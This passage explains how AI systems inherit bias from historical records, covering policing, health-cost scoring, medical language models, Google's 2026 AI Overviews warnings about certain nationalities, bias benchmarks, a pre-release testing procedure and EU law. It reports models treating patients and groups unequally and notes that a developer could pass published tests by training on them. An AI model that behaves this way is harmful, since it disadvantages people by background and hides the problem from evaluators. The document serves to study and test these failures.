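To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later predictions. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already flagged. The direction of this result follows almost automatically from the assumption, and its size depends on the 20% figure, which they didn't measure in any police department.

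In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied to three objections, including that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum answered that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest, and that residents of some areas report more crime than others. Another objection was that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum cited research showing that most drug use happens indoors, but indoor use includes parties and nightclubs, so the estimates remain rough. Even so, it is hard to see how people travelling to parties could produce a 200-fold difference.

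The third objection, that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, is more serious. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it, and most other crimes have none. Police records may be less distorted for crimes that victims usually report. Five years later, The Markup noted that the study hadn't used any predictions made for a police force, and that few independent reviews of such software existed because the companies hadn't released their raw data.

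### Health spending as a proxy for illness

Sometimes the label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program predicts what each patient's care will cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

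Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital. They counted each patient's chronic conditions (*H*) and compared Black and White patients with the same score (*R*). If the score measured illness equally well for both groups, the averages would match:

$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

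On average, Black patients cost more per year than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they were also considerably sicker, with 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. Spending per condition was therefore about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending to unequal access to care. Because of this difference, a program could predict costs correctly and still give a Black patient the same score as a healthier White patient. To estimate the effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. The Black share of patients receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

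The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on its own national data. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the data covered nearly 3.7 million patients and that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. Optum and the researchers tested a version that also predicted health. This cut the excess to about 8,000, an 84% drop, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

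Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that in October 2019, New York regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to stop using the program or show that there was no problem with it.

The improvement came from changing the label, which was possible because the hospital also recorded diagnoses. But diagnoses also depend on access to care, since a patient who seldom sees a doctor will have fewer recorded conditions. The original gap may therefore have been larger than 4.8 against 3.8, and the new version could still underestimate some patients' needs.

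### A newspaper's subject labels

Old records can also determine the categories a system uses. Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, examined a program that assigns subject labels to news stories. It represented words with an embedding computed from Google News, and it was trained on *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007 and the labels the newspaper had given them. One label was "blacks", which the newspaper had applied to 22,332 articles.

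The researchers tested which words affected the label's score by removing or changing words in 20 articles from each of four collections. Words such as "racial" and "racism" raised it, as did "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". The label had become a partial detector of stories about racism. Many of the highest-scoring articles from the old *Times* and from national media in 2023 were about police, juries and lawsuits. The program's predictions were less certain for articles from news outlets that serve Black communities, which contained fewer stories about police and more about individuals.

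Bhargava and colleagues also tested a few hand-picked recent stories. A Fox News story about hostility towards Asian Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic scored 0.35, above the 0.2 threshold at which their tool displays a label, mainly because it contained the word "racism". A CNN story on the same subject scored 0.04. Labels for Asian Americans were too rare in the old articles for the program to include them, so it couldn't have labelled either story correctly. Of four stories about Black Lives Matter, three scored between 0.65 and 0.77. The fourth mostly used the abbreviation "BLM" and scored 0.02.

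These examples show specific ways the program can fail, but six stories are too few to establish an error rate. Savage (2025), in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, writes that the program entirely missed stories that used only "BLM", but the study tested just one such story. The pattern is still plausible, because the program learned from articles up to 2007 and has no examples of how journalists use a term that appeared later.

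### Emergency patients with different backgrounds

Language models now give medical advice, and their training text includes descriptions of how doctors have treated people. Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and colleagues tested nine such models in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, changing the patient's background but not the clinical details, and the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

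The models recommended advanced scans such as MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. A forecast based on unequal access to care would have predicted this, but not the results for some other groups. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were more likely to send patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

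More care isn't always better, because an unnecessary procedure carries risks and a needless psychiatric referral can distract from the illness that brought someone to hospital.

The study can't show where the models learned these differences. Medical papers that report higher rates of depression in a group could lead a model to recommend a psychiatric assessment for any member of that group, even if its training text contained no prejudiced notes. Instructions in the prompt helped somewhat, reducing bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF.

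The pattern also varies by model and task. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested higher transfer rates for uninsured patients and a lower need for pain medication in women. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave out ethnic minorities when writing cases for medical students.

### Judgements in medical notes

Clinical notes combine facts with the writer's opinion of the patient. Terms such as "non-compliant" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unreliable account) can cast doubt on what the patient says. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* warns that staff can copy such terms from one note to the next, and later readers may take them as objective information.

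*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. The rate also depends on the definition, since researchers may count subtle judgements in phrasing as well as words like "junkie". In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients had higher odds than White patients of having stigmatising language in their notes. But they also had 19% higher odds of language that respected their preferences or autonomy, so a measure of average tone could hide part of the difference.

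Patients whose notes contain such language may receive less attention. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* cites research in which nurses' home visits averaged 46 minutes for these patients and 70 minutes for others. The wording may not have caused the difference, because a nurse who dislikes a patient might both write a harsher note and leave sooner.

*Artificial Intolerance* provides better evidence of cause, as stigmatising notes made language models recommend less intensive treatment. Models also write notes, and *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* warns that they can reproduce the language of the notes they were trained on. If staff file a model's summary without correcting it, one clinician's opinion could reach later readers and models as part of the record. This resembles the policing loop, except that the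 model repeats a judgement instead of directing the search for new evidence.

### Why cases can't give a rate

Cases like these can show that a system learned from biased records, and sometimes how, but not how often this happens. People learned about them in unusual ways. Two lecturers complained about St George's, people familiar with Amazon's project spoke to a reporter, PredPol had published its algorithm, and a hospital gave researchers its data. These systems are not a random sample of those in use, and a fair system is less likely to attract a complaint or a news story. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that health risk tools of this general type cover about 200 million Americans a year. That figure indicates how many people a common flaw could affect, but not how many of the tools have it.

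Counting the published studies that found bias doesn't show how biased the models are. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies and reported that 22 found bias. They warn that researchers are less likely to publish negative results. Their count also looks too high, because their own summaries describe three studies that found no significant bias and a fourth that found very little. Even a correct count would only show what proportion of studies found some bias, and a study can find some in a model that treats nearly all patients alike.

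Estimating a rate would require running the same test on a representative sample of the systems institutions use. Developers' documents can't yet provide this rate for medicine. Omar and colleagues cite a survey of AI clinical decision tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. None of the surveyed tools included an evaluation of bias.

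## Predicting failures before release

People discovered most of the failures in institutional systems only after the systems had started making decisions. A developer can look for such failures before release by using the old material to make a specific forecast and then testing it. The procedure has six steps. In an invented example, a landlord in Brussels wants a chatbot to answer tenants who write in about their neighbours, and plans to fine-tune an existing chat model on ten years of its complaint log.

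1. Find out who made the record, when, and for what purpose. Caretakers wrote the landlord's log to decide which complaints needed a visit. It therefore covers neighbours whom somebody complained about and leaves out the quiet ones, and it mixes facts with the caretakers' opinions. The chat model also learned from web text, whose authors and dates the landlord can only estimate from public corpora.

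2. List the groups into which the record sorts people. The log has boxes for "student", "family", "foreign national" and "on benefits". These boxes also merge people. Moroccans and Italians share one of them, so the landlord would need another source, such as complaints to an equality body, to learn whether caretakers treated them differently. It should also include a comparison that ought to show nothing, such as tenants in odd- and even-numbered flats. A large gap there would point to a fault in the test.

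3. Delete the names of the groups and see what still gives them away. First names, the block of flats and a prepaid electricity meter could all do so. Dialect could too, as matched guise tests have shown. One check is to train a small program to guess the group from whatever remains. If it does much better than chance, a large model can probably pick up the same clues. If it fails, the clues may still be there, because a small program misses things that a large one notices.

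4. Predict the direction and form of the failure, and state a probability. The landlord might give 60% to the chatbot suggesting a call to the police more often when the neighbour has a Moroccan name than when the name is Italian, 25% to no detectable gap, and 15% to a gap the other way. The last figure should seldom be near zero, since hiring models have often favoured the groups that employers disfavoured. A forecaster can be more confident when a system learns from past decisions of the same kind as the ones it will make.

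5. Write paired tests in every language the tenants use. Many of the harmful associations in *StereoTales* were specific to one or two languages, so an English test is a poor substitute for a French or Dutch one. The tests should include the complaints, bare remarks and half-finished sentences that people type, as well as proper questions.

6. Repeat the tests after every correction. The landlord should keep the old pairs and add new wordings that the engineers have not seen, because a correction may work only on the sentences that prompted it. It should also test groups that did well the first time. The evidence that hostility moves from one target to another is weak, but the check costs little.

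Replacing the model is also a correction. Le Jeune and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its main characters women, while GPT-5 Mini, from the same company, made about 60% of them men. Results for one version can therefore mislead people about the next.

### One test with 500 pairs

Suppose the landlord writes 500 pairs of messages, each with one version about a neighbour from group A and one about a neighbour from group B. Nothing in the messages suggests danger. The chatbot adds a safety warning to 40 of the messages about group A and 15 of those about group B:

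| | Warns about B | Doesn't warn about B |
|---|---|---|
| **Warns about A** | 7 | 33 |
| **Doesn't warn about A** | 8 | 452 |

In 459 pairs the chatbot treated both groups alike, and these pairs don't help to show which group it warns about more. If it had no leaning, the other 41 pairs would split roughly evenly, like 41 coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even, where *b* is the number of pairs with a warning only about A and *c* the number with a warning only about B:

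$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(33 - 8)^2}{41} = 15.2$$

Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if it exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance about one time in 20. Forty-one coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 33 to 8 only about once in 9,000 attempts.

The test shows that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure how large the gap is. The chatbot warned about group A in 8% of messages and group B in 3%, a gap of 5 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2.5 to 7.5). The landlord should report this gap along with the test result of 15.2, because with enough pairs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

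Testing too few pairs can hide a real bias. With 50 pairs and the same underlying rates, the landlord might get a warning only about A in 3 pairs and only about B in 1. Four coin tosses split at least that unevenly more than half the time, so the landlord couldn't tell the bias from chance.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the landlord made its 500 pairs by putting 50 names into each of ten sentences, one odd sentence could produce most of the 33 warnings. It would be safer to write many different messages and check whether the gap remains when any one is left out.

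Testing many groups creates false alarms. Forty-five nationalities form 990 possible comparisons, and even if the chatbot treated them all alike, about 50 would exceed 3.84 by chance. Le Jeune and colleagues used stricter thresholds to account for the number of tests. The landlord could instead name its few most important comparisons in advance, which step 4 already requires.

Someone also has to decide which answers count as warnings. Language models can label thousands of answers cheaply, but they may share the bias being tested. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked their 23 models to rate how harmful each association was, the models' ratings correlated with the human panel's at 0.64. The models tended to underestimate harm in associations about income, education and similar traits, and to overestimate it for gender. A landlord that relied only on a model's labels might therefore miss a bias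 against tenants on benefits, so people should label a sample as well.

The landlord also needs pairs in which the neighbour has made a real threat and the chatbot should warn the tenant, whichever group the neighbour belongs to. Otherwise the landlord could close the gap by removing all the warnings. The first 500 pairs would then show no difference between groups, but a tenant in danger would get no advice.

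### Ready-made tests of known stereotypes

Developers can test a model for many documented stereotypes with questions that researchers have already written. The best known collection is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. It has more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions in English, covering nine characteristics such as age, disability and nationality. For each stereotype, the researchers cited a source showing that it exists in American culture, so each question tests for a failure they had historical reason to expect.

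Half the questions are deliberately ambiguous. One might describe a Belgian and a Moroccan standing outside a bank and ask which of them was planning to rob it. The choices are the Belgian, the Moroccan and "not enough information", and only the last is correct. The other version adds a sentence that identifies who was planning the robbery, and the model should name that person even if the answer goes against the stereotype. A companion question asks who was *not* planning a robbery, which helps detect a model that tends to name the same group whatever the question.

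Both versions matter. A model that always answered "not enough information" would get every ambiguous question right and every clear one wrong. For the ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues calculate a bias score from the accuracy and from the direction of the errors:

$$\text{bias score} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \left( 2 \times \frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1 \right)$$

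The part in large brackets is 1 if every error fits the stereotype, 0 if the errors are evenly divided, and −1 if they all go against it. Suppose a model gets 997 of 1,000 ambiguous questions right and all three errors fit the stereotype. Its bias score is 0.003 × 1, or 0.003. The score is close to zero because the model rarely guesses, even though every guess fit the stereotype.

Recent models seldom guess. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 99.7%. Le Jeune and colleagues describe the well-known bias tests as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Their study comes from Giskard, which LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes as a specialist in AI security. Such a company benefits if developers think the standard tests are inadequate, but scores this high do leave little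 room for improvement.

A model can get such a score and still have covert biases because BBQ makes the right behaviour unusually easy to recognise. The questions name the groups and make the accusation plain, and the choices include a safe answer. The test has also been public since 2022, so its questions or close imitations may have entered training text. A request for a story about a banker has none of these features, and neither does a tenant's message in dialect, which doesn't name the group or offer a list of answers.

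All 23 models in *StereoTales* wrote stories containing associations that even they rated as harmful when researchers asked them directly. A developer should therefore treat a low BBQ score as a serious warning, but still run harder tests if the score is high.

SHADES (Mitchell et al., 2025) addresses the reliance on American stereotypes by collecting more than 300 stereotypes in 16 languages and noting the regions where people recognise each one. The Brussels landlord could use it to find French and Dutch stereotypes that an English-speaking team would not think of. The landlord would still have to turn the relevant entries into messages that tenants might send, because the entries alone can't show how a chatbot would treat a tenant's neighbour.

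### Alone with an Italian, alone with an Algerian

The procedure can be tried out in hindsight on an August 2026 incident involving AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. On 20 August, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed a Reddit user's finding. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the summary's advice was to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. The summary also included a note that being alone with another person is a concern only if one feels threatened.

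The comparison that made the story famous in France came three days later, in a video by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) reports the wording. The summary advised a woman alone with an Italian to enjoy the Italian charm, but to trust her intuition if she did not feel safe. For a woman alone with an Algerian, the summary's second sentence gave the police number and an emergency text line in case she felt in danger.

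Neither summary stated that Algerians are dangerous, and both mentioned safety. The bias was in what came first and in the phone numbers, so a filter for insults would have passed both summaries, and only someone who read them side by side would have seen the problem.

Google replied on X on 20 August that "the results for this type of search are not what they should be", according to Hajdari's *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026). It promised improvements and said that the answers varied with the exact search and did not single out one group. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) adds that Google blamed the word "alone" for triggering a safety flag. That could explain why warnings appeared at all, but the flag should have affected the Italian query as much as the Algerian one.

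Hajdari writes that by 26 August, HuffPost's journalists could no longer get the old answers, and the AI instead asked for context or replied in general terms. But Capoccia (2026), in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, tested about 45 nationalities in Italian on 26 and 27 August, and five still produced an identical message with emergency numbers. Reversing the roles, so that a man was alone with a woman, removed the warning for every nationality except Albanian.

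Results also differed between testers. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, got the warning for Muslims but not for Christians or Hindus. A week later Capoccia got the reverse:

| Tester and date | Language | Safety warning | No such warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangermann and Christian, by 20 August | English | African, Indian | British |
| Mitra, about 20 August | English | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
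| Alicia C'est Tout, 23 August | French | Algerian | Italian (mild caution only) |
| Capoccia, 26–27 August | Italian | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian, Albanian, Christian, white | Indian, Chinese, German, Norwegian, Israeli, Muslim, Black |

Differences in language, place or date could explain the reversal. Google might also have corrected the answers only for the groups in the first complaints, which would remove a warning about Muslims and keep one about Christians. That is only a guess, and Capoccia notes that users had also posted warnings about white people and Christians from English and French searches.

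Chance is another possible cause. Mitra, who studies search systems, suggests that Google may sample from several possible answers, so the same query can get different ones. Suppose a system adds a warning to 30% of its answers to such queries, regardless of the group named. Someone who runs the query once for each of two groups has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of seeing a warning only for the first. If 1,000 people tried it, about 210 would get the kind of screenshot people share, one that seems to prove bias against the first group.

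Chance can't easily explain the whole pattern, because testers working separately in three languages got warnings mostly for African and Asian groups and friendlier answers for western Europeans. Outlook India's *Call The Police* (2026) describes a test for the German broadcaster DW in which Colombian and South African men also drew warnings. But a list of nationalities that drew warnings doesn't show how often each one did. Measuring the gap would have required repeating many wordings many times, as in the landlord's 500 pairs.

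Saliou also found the problem outside search summaries when she tried similar prompts on the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude chatbots. All three were less favourable to several African nationalities, to varying degrees, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when she rephrased the remark as a question, so a developer that tested only remarks could have wrongly concluded that those two models were free of the problem.

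### Which step would have caught it

The first four steps would have put Algerians on the list. Hostile writing about North Africans is common in France, and Saeed and colleagues had already found that models linked Arabs with terrorism when asked for a stereotyped group. A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that a French-language system would portray Algerians as more threatening than Italians. The forecast would have been much vaguer about the form the failure would take. Little in the history of French prejudice suggests that the system would show an emergency number, or that a remark typed into a search box would trigger it.

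Step 5 was the best chance of catching the failure. A set of French pairs about ordinary encounters (sharing a lift, taking a taxi, being alone with someone) would probably have exposed the difference if it included bare remarks. Testers would not have needed to predict the wording accurately, because varied tests can find failures in unexpected forms. Step 6 would then have caught the warnings that remained in Italian after the English answers had improved.

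Google also had a recent reason to run such tests. In late July, users objected that its summaries differed between searches about wanting only a white doctor and searches about wanting only a black doctor. Google replied that the summary seemed to be relying on particular web pages for that search and said its teams would work on it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). If a team had then tested paired queries in general, not only those about doctors, it might have found the August problem first.

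The July case suggests that developers should also run the same pairs with and without search, because a summary depends on both the model and the pages the search engine finds. Google pointed out that the Gemini chatbot did not give the disputed answer to the doctor queries. In August, however, the chatbot showed a similar pattern to the summaries, which makes it less likely that a few bad web pages were the whole cause.

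This account makes the procedure look better than it is, because anyone who writes the tests now already knows the groups, the languages and the word "alone". In July the phrase was one of thousands that a tester might have tried. *StereoTales* combined 79 characteristics with 36 story situations, which gives 2,844 prompts in each language before any changes in wording, and search engine requests vary far more. A team with a limited budget could have followed all six steps and missed this phrase.

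In hindsight, it is also easy to remember only the forecasts that would have succeeded. Someone who read the old record in July might have predicted warnings in Italian about Muslims, but Capoccia found none. Few people would have predicted the warnings about Christians, or those about Chinese people that one English-speaking user reported. Haitians have long faced hostile treatment, yet Hajdari mentions that a query about a Haitian got the sensible reply that nationality made no difference. A fair score for the procedure would have to count all of these cases.

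### Forecasts made in advance

The fair way to judge the procedure is to register forecasts before a model comes out and score all of them afterwards. Very few people seem to have done this for bias. Researchers often state a hypothesis before they run a test, but it is usually about a model that already exists, and they seldom attach a probability. No published record appears to show whether someone who has studied an archive predicts a model's biases better than someone who hasn't.

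Work on human prejudice suggests why predicting failures before release would be worthwhile. In their Ku Klux Klan study, Primbs and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect in advance, so the opposite result counted against the theory. If they had looked at the data first, they could easily have presented that result as what history would suggest.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. The landlord gave 60% to more warnings about Moroccan names, 25% to no gap and 15% to a gap the other way. If the first outcome occurs, the score is

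$$(0.60 - 1)^2 + (0.25 - 0)^2 + (0.15 - 0)^2 = 0.245$$

Lower scores are better. Giving each outcome a probability of one third would have scored 0.667 whatever happened, so the landlord's forecast would have done better than an even split. If the gap had gone the other way, the same forecast would have scored 1.145, which is much worse. A confident forecast does better than an even split only when it gets the direction right, which is a good reason to be cautious about hiring and similar decisions.

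A single forecast can't test a forecasting method, because it could be right by chance. A forecaster would need dozens, including some for groups with no history of conflict, and would have to record and date them before seeing any output from the model. The forecasts should also be compared with a crude rule that always predicts worse treatment for the group people have disfavoured. If forecasts based on detailed reading of old newspapers are no more accurate than that rule, the reading adds nothing to the forecast, though it may still help with choosing words for the tests.

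Developers can reasonably object to publishing the forecasts early, because a company could train its model on the listed examples and pass the tests without improving elsewhere. Forecasters could prevent this by publishing each forecast's group, direction and setting, but keeping the exact test sentences private until the model is released.

### What standards and law require

Official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already covers parts of the procedure. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270, March 2022) divides bias into three kinds: systemic, which includes historical and institutional bias; statistical and computational; and human. It mainly argues that developers concentrate too much on the statistical kind, and it recommends that they also examine where a dataset came from,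 how people will use the system, and whom its mistakes might harm.

The publication is voluntary guidance, despite the word "standard" in its title. It sets no maximum gap between groups and no penalty for ignoring it. A developer could follow it carefully and still have to decide whether a gap of 5 percentage points, like the landlord's, is acceptable.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act is legally binding and closer to the first steps of the procedure. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, decide university admissions or assess people's credit. Their developers must document where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect,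 prevent and reduce them. The article singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in the policing loop.

Developers must also look for gaps in the data and consider the place and setting where the system will operate. These rules would today cover a program like the one at St George's, and would cover Amazon's recruiting tool if a company offered it in Europe.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Developers therefore need to check which date applies to their system.

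Search summaries are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 10 would not have required Google to look for the August failure, whatever the date. The landlord's chatbot probably falls outside the list too, provided it only answers messages and doesn't help decide who receives a public benefit. The duty is strongest for systems that allocate something, but the incident that drew the most attention in 2026 involved portrayal.

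Article 10 also affects how developers can search for proxies. To find out whether a block of flats or a first name reveals ethnic origin, the landlord would need to know the ethnic origin of some real tenants, and European law restricts the use of such data. The article lets developers of high-risk systems use this data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and only under strict conditions such as deleting it afterwards. Paired tests with invented people don't need this data, so they are the easiest part of the procedure to carry out lawfully.
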